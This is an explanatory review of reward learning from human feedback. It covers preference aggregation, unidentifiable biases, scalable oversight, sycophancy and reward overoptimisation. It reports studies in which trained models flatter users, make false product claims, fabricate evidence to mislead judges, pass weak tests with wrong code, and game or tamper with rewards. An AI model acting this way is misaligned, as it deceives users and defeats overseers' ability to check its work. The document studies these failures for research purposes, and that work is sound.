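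Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that this happens generally. When people's choices depend on information the program doesn't have, such as who the labeller is or what instructions the labeller had, the fitted reward ranks options as a voting rule called the Borda count would, by their average rate of winning. The Borda count is a reasonable voting rule, and in this example *B* may well be the better compromise. But the designer may not realise that the fitted reward is in effect the result of a vote, or that the choice of questions can decide the winner. The result also doesn't reflect how much each person cares. If two people slightly prefer *A* and a third person would suffer badly from it, error-free comparisons between *A* and *B* still favour *A* by two to one.

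Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. The designer can take a wide range as a sign that people may disagree, but must still decide whose wishes should count.

### Learning the biases along with the reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a program cannot separate people's biases from their wants using behaviour alone, so it must assume something about how people choose. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

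An owner who always takes the detour could be any of these people:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Dislikes wear on the rug | Chooses well |
| Likes wear on the rug | Always chooses the worst option |
| Indifferent to everything | Takes the detour regardless |

Watching the owner in more rooms does not help, because each description can be extended to cover whatever the owner does there. This problem is therefore worse than the ambiguities in the previous section, because feedback from a second environment could remove some of those. If a program knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy it chooses, some reward function compatible with the owner's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

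When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct description must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and a program that can do that needs only a few more lines to describe a planner that ignores the reward and always behaves that way. The absurd third description is therefore almost as short as any correct description can be. A few lines can also turn the first description into its opposite by reversing both the reward and the planner, so simplicity cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

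These proofs assume a computer language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible description is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible description has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are irrational, which suggests that behaviour alone does not determine this.

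The result matters more for less obvious biases. Nobody thinks that an owner who avoids the rug wants to wear it out. But if an owner keeps picking clips that end near the door, the owner may want the robot near the door or may just remember those clips better, and an observer cannot tell which from the choices alone.

The solution is to make normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot justify. The Boltzmann model is one, since it assumes that people choose better options more often, which rules out an owner who always picks the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

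A weaker assumption might leave more for the program to learn. It could start from a planner close to the Boltzmann model and adjust it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. Or it could learn the person's biases from tasks where the reward is known and assume they are the same elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the human model and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach ran into significant practical difficulties. Designers can also add known biases by hand, such as a dislike of risk or a preference for immediate rewards. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong human model caused large errors in the learned reward, and a more accurate one reduced them.

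## Whether people can judge what the agent does

A perfect model of how owners choose is of little use if the owner cannot tell which trip went better. To support premise 5, Leike and colleagues assume that judging an outcome often takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights than producing it.

This assumption is weaker than premise 5 requires, because a task can be easier to judge than to do and still be too hard for people to judge. For example, checking a long proof is easier than finding it, but most people can't do either.

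### Quick checks and peer review

Leike and colleagues draw support from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Their example is finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find one, but anyone can check a proposed trip by ticking off the points. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that many of them cannot be solved quickly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports the same gap in language models that learned to recognise valid round trips without being able to produce them.

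However, NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so examples from it cannot show that human tasks usually have this property. Even for round trips, there is no known quick way to confirm, in general, that a map has none. The evidence from language models is also mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no advantage for checking over answering on factual questions, and another in which models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them. It argues, however, that neither result disproves that facts are easier to check than to produce.

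Peer review is an everyday example. Leike and colleagues point out that writing an excellent research paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, while reviewers routinely assess such papers. But their assessments can be wrong, because reviewers usually read a paper without repeating its experiments, so an invented result can look just like a real one.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption more directly. They asked 32 graduates either to answer exam questions or to judge two other people's worked answers. Judges were more accurate than answerers on all five types of question (83 per cent against 66 per cent in mathematics, and 58 against 49 in English). But in mathematics, judging took as long as answering, about 15 minutes. Part of the gain also came from pooling people's work, since a majority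 vote among five separate mathematics answers was right 82 per cent of the time.

### Yes-or-no answers and delayed effects

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for questions with few possible answers. Someone who does not know whether a mushroom is safe to eat cannot tell whether "yes" is the right answer. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This works only if the explanation for a wrong answer looks worse than the explanation for a right one.

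Other outcomes take time to appear. Leike and colleagues give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a milder case, in which customers rate a shopping chatbot before they find out whether the product suits them. If a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and no model on sale has it, the chatbot may still get a good rating by falsely claiming that one does.

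They trained one chatbot on ratings from straight after the conversation and another on ratings from after a simulated outcome. They then ran a study with 200 people:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
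| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Someone who saw only the first row could not have told which chatbot was better. The remedy works because the chatbot's claims cannot change the simulated outcome. However, it requires a reasonable simulation, which is easier to build for a television than for an ecosystem.

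### Learning to persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The 35 reading judges and 10 programming judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

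For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate the judges' habit of writing simple tests.

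| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, but the outputs were barely more often correct. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after training. The model gave an argument every time, so these results cast doubt on the idea that explanations fix the problems with yes-or-no questions. After training, it invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the judges wrote. Unlike a person who reads only an installation log, these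 judges could see everything they needed, but they lacked the time to check it.

The models were small and the time limits tight, so these rates are a record of 2024 and not an estimate for current systems.

### Sycophancy

A model can win approval by agreeing with the user, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it praised bad ideas and endorsed dangerous decisions. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

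*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a small bias in comparisons can have a large effect. Suppose people prefer a response that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the endorsement gets a reward higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of the endorsement by e raised to the power of this difference times the strength of training. At a strength of 5, a model that endorsed the belief half the time before training does so 88 per cent of the time afterwards.

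The reward can be higher for correction even when endorsement wins most comparisons. If an endorsement wins 60 per cent of the time against each of nine corrections but only 1 per cent of the time against a tenth, its average log-odds are negative, so it gets a lower reward than correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour responses that endorse a user's mistake. They used prompts in which the user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections for each. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

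Favorable claims, like agreement, can look good to a judge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF made an assistant claim more often that a product had a desirable feature. The increase was larger when the assistant had no information about the feature than when it had information that the feature was missing.

More recent models still give in when a user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to play a user with a mistaken belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The simulated user argued for up to 25 turns, and the test counted a collapse if the model asserted the belief as a general truth.

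| Model | False facts: collapsed within 5 turns, within 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns, within 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25%, 65% | 0%, 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42%, 74% | 9%, 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50%, 92% | 30%, 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51%, 97% | 41%, 62% |

In 2 to 8 per cent of the false-fact cases, the model failed to state the correct fact at the start. An AI judge scored the replies and agreed with a human on 88 of 100 verdicts. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed, so ignorance does not explain most of them. The study does not establish how much training on human feedback contributed, because the only model without it gave replies too repetitive for a fair comparison.

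Evidence also suggests that users do not want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money, with or without a chatbot's advice. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Users found a deliberately more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

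### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, earlier agents help people judge later ones. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading two novels for every comparison would take too long, so the user first trains assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot, following how the characters develop and checking the grammar. The user can train the summariser by comparing short summaries of a chapter with the chapter itself. The assistants then report on each novel, the user uses their reports to pick the better one, and a reward model learns from these choices. In the next round, the agents trained so far help the user judge a harder task.

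For this to work, each assistant's job must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, and together the jobs must cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, for instance, the novelist can copy other books without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent divide up the judging and another look for anything the first left out.

Some judgements are hard to break into smaller ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. The researchers suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

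Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from round to round. If each round kept 95 per cent of the previous round's accuracy, about 60 per cent would remain after ten rounds. But training might also correct errors, for example by using several assistants or agents that look for mistakes. If researchers could prove that the errors stay within a limit, they could argue, as in a proof by induction, that every agent in the chain is aligned.

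The exam study by Wen, Lou and colleagues comes close to testing such a chain, though it trained no agents. People judged AI answers, then AI judgements of answers, then AI judgements of those judgements. The AI did better than the people on the questions used.

| Questions and AI model | Person answers alone | Judges AI answers | Judges AI judgements | Judges one level further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
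| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Judging was much easier than answering, but further levels of judging added little, and accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four rows of results. When people wrote all the answers and judgements, accuracy kept rising and reached 94 per cent in mathematics at the last level.

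### Judging with help from AI

Help from an AI can raise people's accuracy without helping them catch its mistakes. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the 37.7 per cent the AI achieved alone. Most of the gain came from participants accepting correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong.

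In a larger study, people with AI help caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than people without it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Unaided groups of three were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that a Claude Sonnet model got wrong, compared with 20.6 per cent for groups who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. When Gemini instead split the task into parts, groups' accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. People did better with help on questions the AI got right, so the overall averages hid the loss. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

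In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster and made them more confident in their verdicts, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI judge of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct outputs.

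The effect of AI assistance on people's judgments depends on the task and the kind of assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an assistant that cited its evidence raised reviewers' accuracy on court cases by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 24 to 34 per cent. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to choose the law that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, their odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times as high with a form of help called evaluative AI as with conventional explanations.

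### Programs, AI judges and rubrics

Developers can also avoid asking people to judge each output. Tests can score a computer program, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, and flattery doesn't change either result. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favours bad outputs, the fault lies in the specification. The specification mattered a great deal in the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, where training on the two simplest tests produced convincing wrong programs. Training on the full set, about 34 tests per problem, produced programs that were correct more often and misled judges far less.

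With rewards like these, the claim that the reward represents a human goal depends on whether someone has written the goal down correctly, and no longer on how people give feedback. For example, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

An AI judge can score work that no test covers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses using written principles, and a reward model learns from its choices. The reward represents the AI judge's opinion, which matches a human goal only as far as the judge has learned that goal. An AI judge can also share people's weaknesses. Liang and colleagues had a language model play the customers who rated their shopping chatbots, and a chatbot trained on its immediate ratings learned to make false promises.

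An AI judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it judges. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for those of people and a model. Wen, Lou and colleagues had a Qwen model judge pairs of its own answers to difficult questions. When both answers were wrong, it found the right answer about 1 per cent of the time.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or an AI judge applies to each output. Anyone can read the criteria and object to them, which is harder to do with a reward computed by a neural network. But the reward then depends on how the judge interprets the rubric, and the rubric's author can forget things, just as the author of a hand-written reward can. For example, a rubric for deliveries might mention the parcel and the rug but not the vase.

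*SPINE* scores a reply as a collapse only if it asserts the false belief without conditions, which keeps borderline replies from inflating the collapse rate. But if a developer used that verdict as a reward, a model could avoid the penalty by mostly agreeing with the user and leaving out the correct fact.

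## What happens when a learned reward is optimised

An error in a learned reward does no harm until optimisation leads an agent to behaviour that the reward misjudges. For example, a rubric that leaves out a vase is harmless until a robot's quickest route runs into the vase. This is why premise 6 requires the reward to stay accurate when an agent optimises it. A reward model is robust if it correctly ranks the behaviours that optimisation finds, even if it is wrong about behaviour that no training run would produce.

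High accuracy on the labelled data does not guarantee robustness, because the labelled clips show what the agent did before training changed its behaviour.

### A rare error that training seeks out

Suppose *w* is 4 and an untrained delivery robot chooses its routes at random. Of every 1,000 trips, about half take the detour (a return of −5), about half cross the rug (−11), and one runs along the rug's fringe. The fringe trip takes 4 steps, 3 of them on the fringe. The owner minds the fringe as much as the rest of the rug, so the trip's true return is −16. The reward model scores the other trips perfectly but treats the fringe as bare floor, so it predicts a return of −4 for the fringe trip.

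If the owner compares random pairs of these trips, only 0.2 per cent of the pairs include a fringe trip, so the model is right at least 99.8 per cent of the time. In 700 comparisons the owner would probably see the fringe once or twice. Now suppose the robot generates several trips and keeps the one with the highest predicted return:

| Trips to choose from | Chance of keeping a fringe trip | Average predicted return | Average true return |
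|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| 10 | 1% | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| 100 | 10% | −4.9 | −6.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −4.4 | −12.0 |
| 5,000 | 99% | −4.0 | −15.9 |

A little selection raises the true return because it replaces crossings with detours. With more selection, the predicted return keeps rising while the true return falls well below its starting point. This is called overoptimisation, and it cannot be detected from the model's accuracy on random pairs.

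### Atari games and GPT-3

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration with neural networks. Agents learned nine games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips, without access to the score. Normally the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. To test the reward models on their own, the researchers froze those from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

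The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games, their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. In most of the experiments, a program chose between the clips using the game's true score, so careless labelling is unlikely to be the cause.

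Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 family in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* responses and the proxy selects one, as in the table above. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself.

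They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the initial policy's. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

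reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and falls back to its starting value at *d* = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

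Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold reward, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Leike and colleagues had pointed out that a more capable agent could behave in more surprising ways but could also be better at avoiding harm. In the experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but policy size had little effect on the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked.

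Random error in the proxy cannot explain the downturn by itself. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the proxy's score and would never fall. A fall requires errors concentrated where the proxy's scores are highest, like the one about the fringe.

### What newer reward models change

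These results are several years old, and the gold reward was a model's output. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the approach with newer models, mainly to find out how much additional comparisons help. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy can improve on the initial one by at most

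σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving *K* applies because a policy that stays close to the initial one cannot concentrate on the best responses. The limit involving *M* applies because comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include. If *pM* is about 1,500, the logarithm is 8 and the gain cannot exceed 4σ, however far the policy moves. Any further movement only gives it more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors.

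The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. Doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons, *M*, to roughly its fourth power, for example from 600 to 130 billion. In experiments, Aouad and colleagues varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward grew in proportion to √(log *M*), which fitted the results far better than *M* or √*M*. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels differed from the error-free ones.

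The study used no human labels and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. It also focused on the peak in true reward, so it provides less information about how steeply the reward falls afterwards. But it gives developers reason to doubt that larger datasets will remove the limit.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

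### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer might hope to find a reward that is simpler than the true one but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that this is almost never possible. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*(true, π) > *J*(true, π′) but *J*(proxy, π) < *J*(proxy, π′)

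where *J* is a policy's average return. Moving from π to π′ then improves the proxy's return and worsens the true one.

Return to the room with the slow route of 9 steps on bare floor. The true *w* is 4, and the proxy has *w* = 3:

| Route | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | −5 | −5 |
| Slow route | −9 | −9 |
| Crossing | −11 | −9 |

The proxy ties two routes where the owner has a preference, but it never reverses a preference between fixed routes. It can do so when the robot chooses at random, because a small share of detours is enough to break the tie in the wrong direction. If the robot crosses the rug nine times out of ten and otherwise takes the detour, its average proxy return is −8.6, better than the slow route's −9, but its average true return is −10.4, which is worse than −9.

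Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. If policies may choose actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally, such as a reward of zero everywhere. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, such as the three fixed routes, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking without ranking every policy equally.

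They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than their theorem, as their own discussion of its limits shows. A proxy is hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the loss is tiny and no learner would ever switch between them. They also cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues with hand-built proxies, where optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before deploying it.

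*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding standard. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the states and actions a base policy visits, and defines such a proxy as hackable if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The model that overrates the fringe is hackable even by this standard. Its predicted returns have a correlation of 0.99 with the true returns over the untrained robot's trips, but the robot that maximises them gets a true return of −16, compared with the untrained robot's average of −8.

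### Gaming and tampering

A robot that walks along the fringe is gaming its reward model, because the program computes the reward as designed but has learned the wrong reward. A robot could also interfere with the computation, which researchers call reward tampering. It might cover the camera that detects the rug or overwrite the file that stores *w*.

The two problems need different remedies. A few labelled clips of the fringe would correct the error about it, but even a perfect reward model gives no protection if the robot can replace the model's output with a larger number. Protecting the file is a computer security problem, and punishing the attempt requires a reward that depends on the file's state.

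Skalse and colleagues attribute the distinction to Leike and colleagues and consider it somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could forbid every form of tampering whose effects appear in the state. One case they mention is hard to classify because a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, which made it look successful. The robot did not alter the camera or the program, but it controlled what they recorded. An agent that persuades its human judges similarly controls the feedback without altering the software.

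### Comparing reward functions without training an agent

Training an agent can reveal that a reward model is bad, but it takes a lot of compute. When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, researchers can instead compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because potential shaping and positive rescaling change the reward values without changing which policies are best.

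Adam Gleave and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function to a standard form that is the same for functions differing only by potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of steps, so differences of scale don't affect the result. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

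The EPIC distance depends on the sample. If fringe steps are as rare in the sample as in the untrained robot's trips, the distance can be small even for a disastrous reward model, since by the same formula a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of only 0.07.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Joar Skalse and others introduced in 2023, is a family of measures designed for the worst case. They also standardise the rewards and remove scale, but take into account how the environment works. If the STARC distance between two rewards is small, a policy change that improves the return under one cannot greatly reduce the return under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some such change does greatly reduce it. STARC therefore puts a bound on the possible damage, which a test for hackability does not do, and nearly all pairs of rewards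 are hackable.

Nobody has the true reward function for a language model, so developers test reward models on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. For a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow", it should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. The best model tested scored 84 per cent overall but only 66 per cent on precise instructions.

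Malik and colleagues checked whether these scores predict practical performance by using 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. But picking from 16 samples is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8.

The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. The benchmark helped mainly to identify the bad reward models, a weakness that other benchmarks shared. Reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 per cent produced similarly good policies if they suited the policy they were training. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. Training a reward model on prompts unlike those used for the policy also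 led to worse policies. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

### Feedback during training

The most direct remedy is to keep asking the owner to compare clips as training continues. An untrained robot rarely walks along the fringe, but once training has made this its usual route, most new clips show it. The owner can then prefer the clips that don't, and the reward model learns that the fringe counts as rug.

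Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. With continued feedback, performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but later comparisons corrected the problem. These drops are harmless in an Atari game, but they are more serious when a person can give feedback only after the damage is done, such as after a robot has broken a vase.

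Continued feedback can also introduce errors. Annotators sometimes tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Continued feedback also depends on people recognising the exploit, which is harder when the agent's output is built to convince them.

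A designer can also start from a flawed reward and use feedback to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a reward repaired this way does at least as well as a reference policy. This rules out hacking by the weaker standard but does not show that the policy is close to the best possible.

### Staying close to a reference policy

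Developers of language models usually subtract from the learned reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the initial policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with predicted return, as in the sycophancy example. Stronger training corresponds to a weaker penalty.

In the fringe example, the initial probability of a fringe trip is 0.001. At an optimisation strength of 1, the robot takes the detour on 99 per cent of trips and the fringe on 0.5 per cent, which is nearly ideal. At a strength of 10, it takes the fringe on 98 per cent of trips. The penalty works only while the fringe's low initial probability outweighs its inflated score, and we cannot tell from the reward model at what strength it will stop working.

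Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training earlier. Policies trained with and without it had about the same gold reward at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warned that this might depend on the training settings. The result suggests that how far a policy moves from its starting point matters more than the method used to limit that movement. According to the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the permitted distance should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

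KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk. Changing a model's choice of synonyms can increase it without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. A limit on KL divergence also doesn't distinguish good unexpected behaviour from bad. If the untrained robot had taken the detour once in a thousand trips, the same penalty would have held it back from doing so.

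### Ensembles and pessimism

Reward models trained separately may make similar predictions about familiar behaviour but different ones about unfamiliar behaviour. A designer can train several models, called an ensemble, and treat differences between their predictions as a warning. Suppose three models all predict −5 for the detour, but predict −4, −4 and −6 for the fringe. The average for the fringe is about −4.7, so a robot that maximises the average still chooses the fringe. A pessimistic robot uses the lowest prediction for each option, which is −6 for the fringe, so it takes the detour.

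Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 theoretical result by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that supports pessimism. A policy trained on the reward that best fits the comparisons can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Aouad and colleagues also cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimisation. One of these, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

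An ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake. If all three models learned from clips in which the fringe never appeared and all predict −4, the lowest prediction is also −4. Pessimism can also make a robot avoid a new shortcut that the owner would have welcomed, because the models' predictions for it differ.

### Separating real features from spurious ones

A designer can try to remove the errors an agent would exploit instead of limiting how hard it optimises. Many of these errors come from spurious features, which correlate with good responses in the labelled data but don't make them good. If longer answers tend to win comparisons because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will then pad its answers. Older remedies, such as a separate score for length, require the designer to identify the feature in advance.

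Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. Another term in the training objective requires the two parts together to preserve the original information.

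They tested the method on mathematics and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter models. They report more accurate reward models, better policies after reinforcement learning, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. It is less clear why the method works. If length helps to predict the labels, the second predictor causes length to be removed from the unused part, while training favours keeping it in the part that determines the reward. The training objective does not identify which useful predictors are the real reasons for people's choices.

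Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove when the separation is possible. One of their theorems assumes that the designer can measure the spurious feature, such as length. If the features that depend on length vary enough with it, a program can recover everything in the responses that is independent of length. Keeping only that part removes padding, but also any real merit that tends to come with length, such as a more complete explanation.

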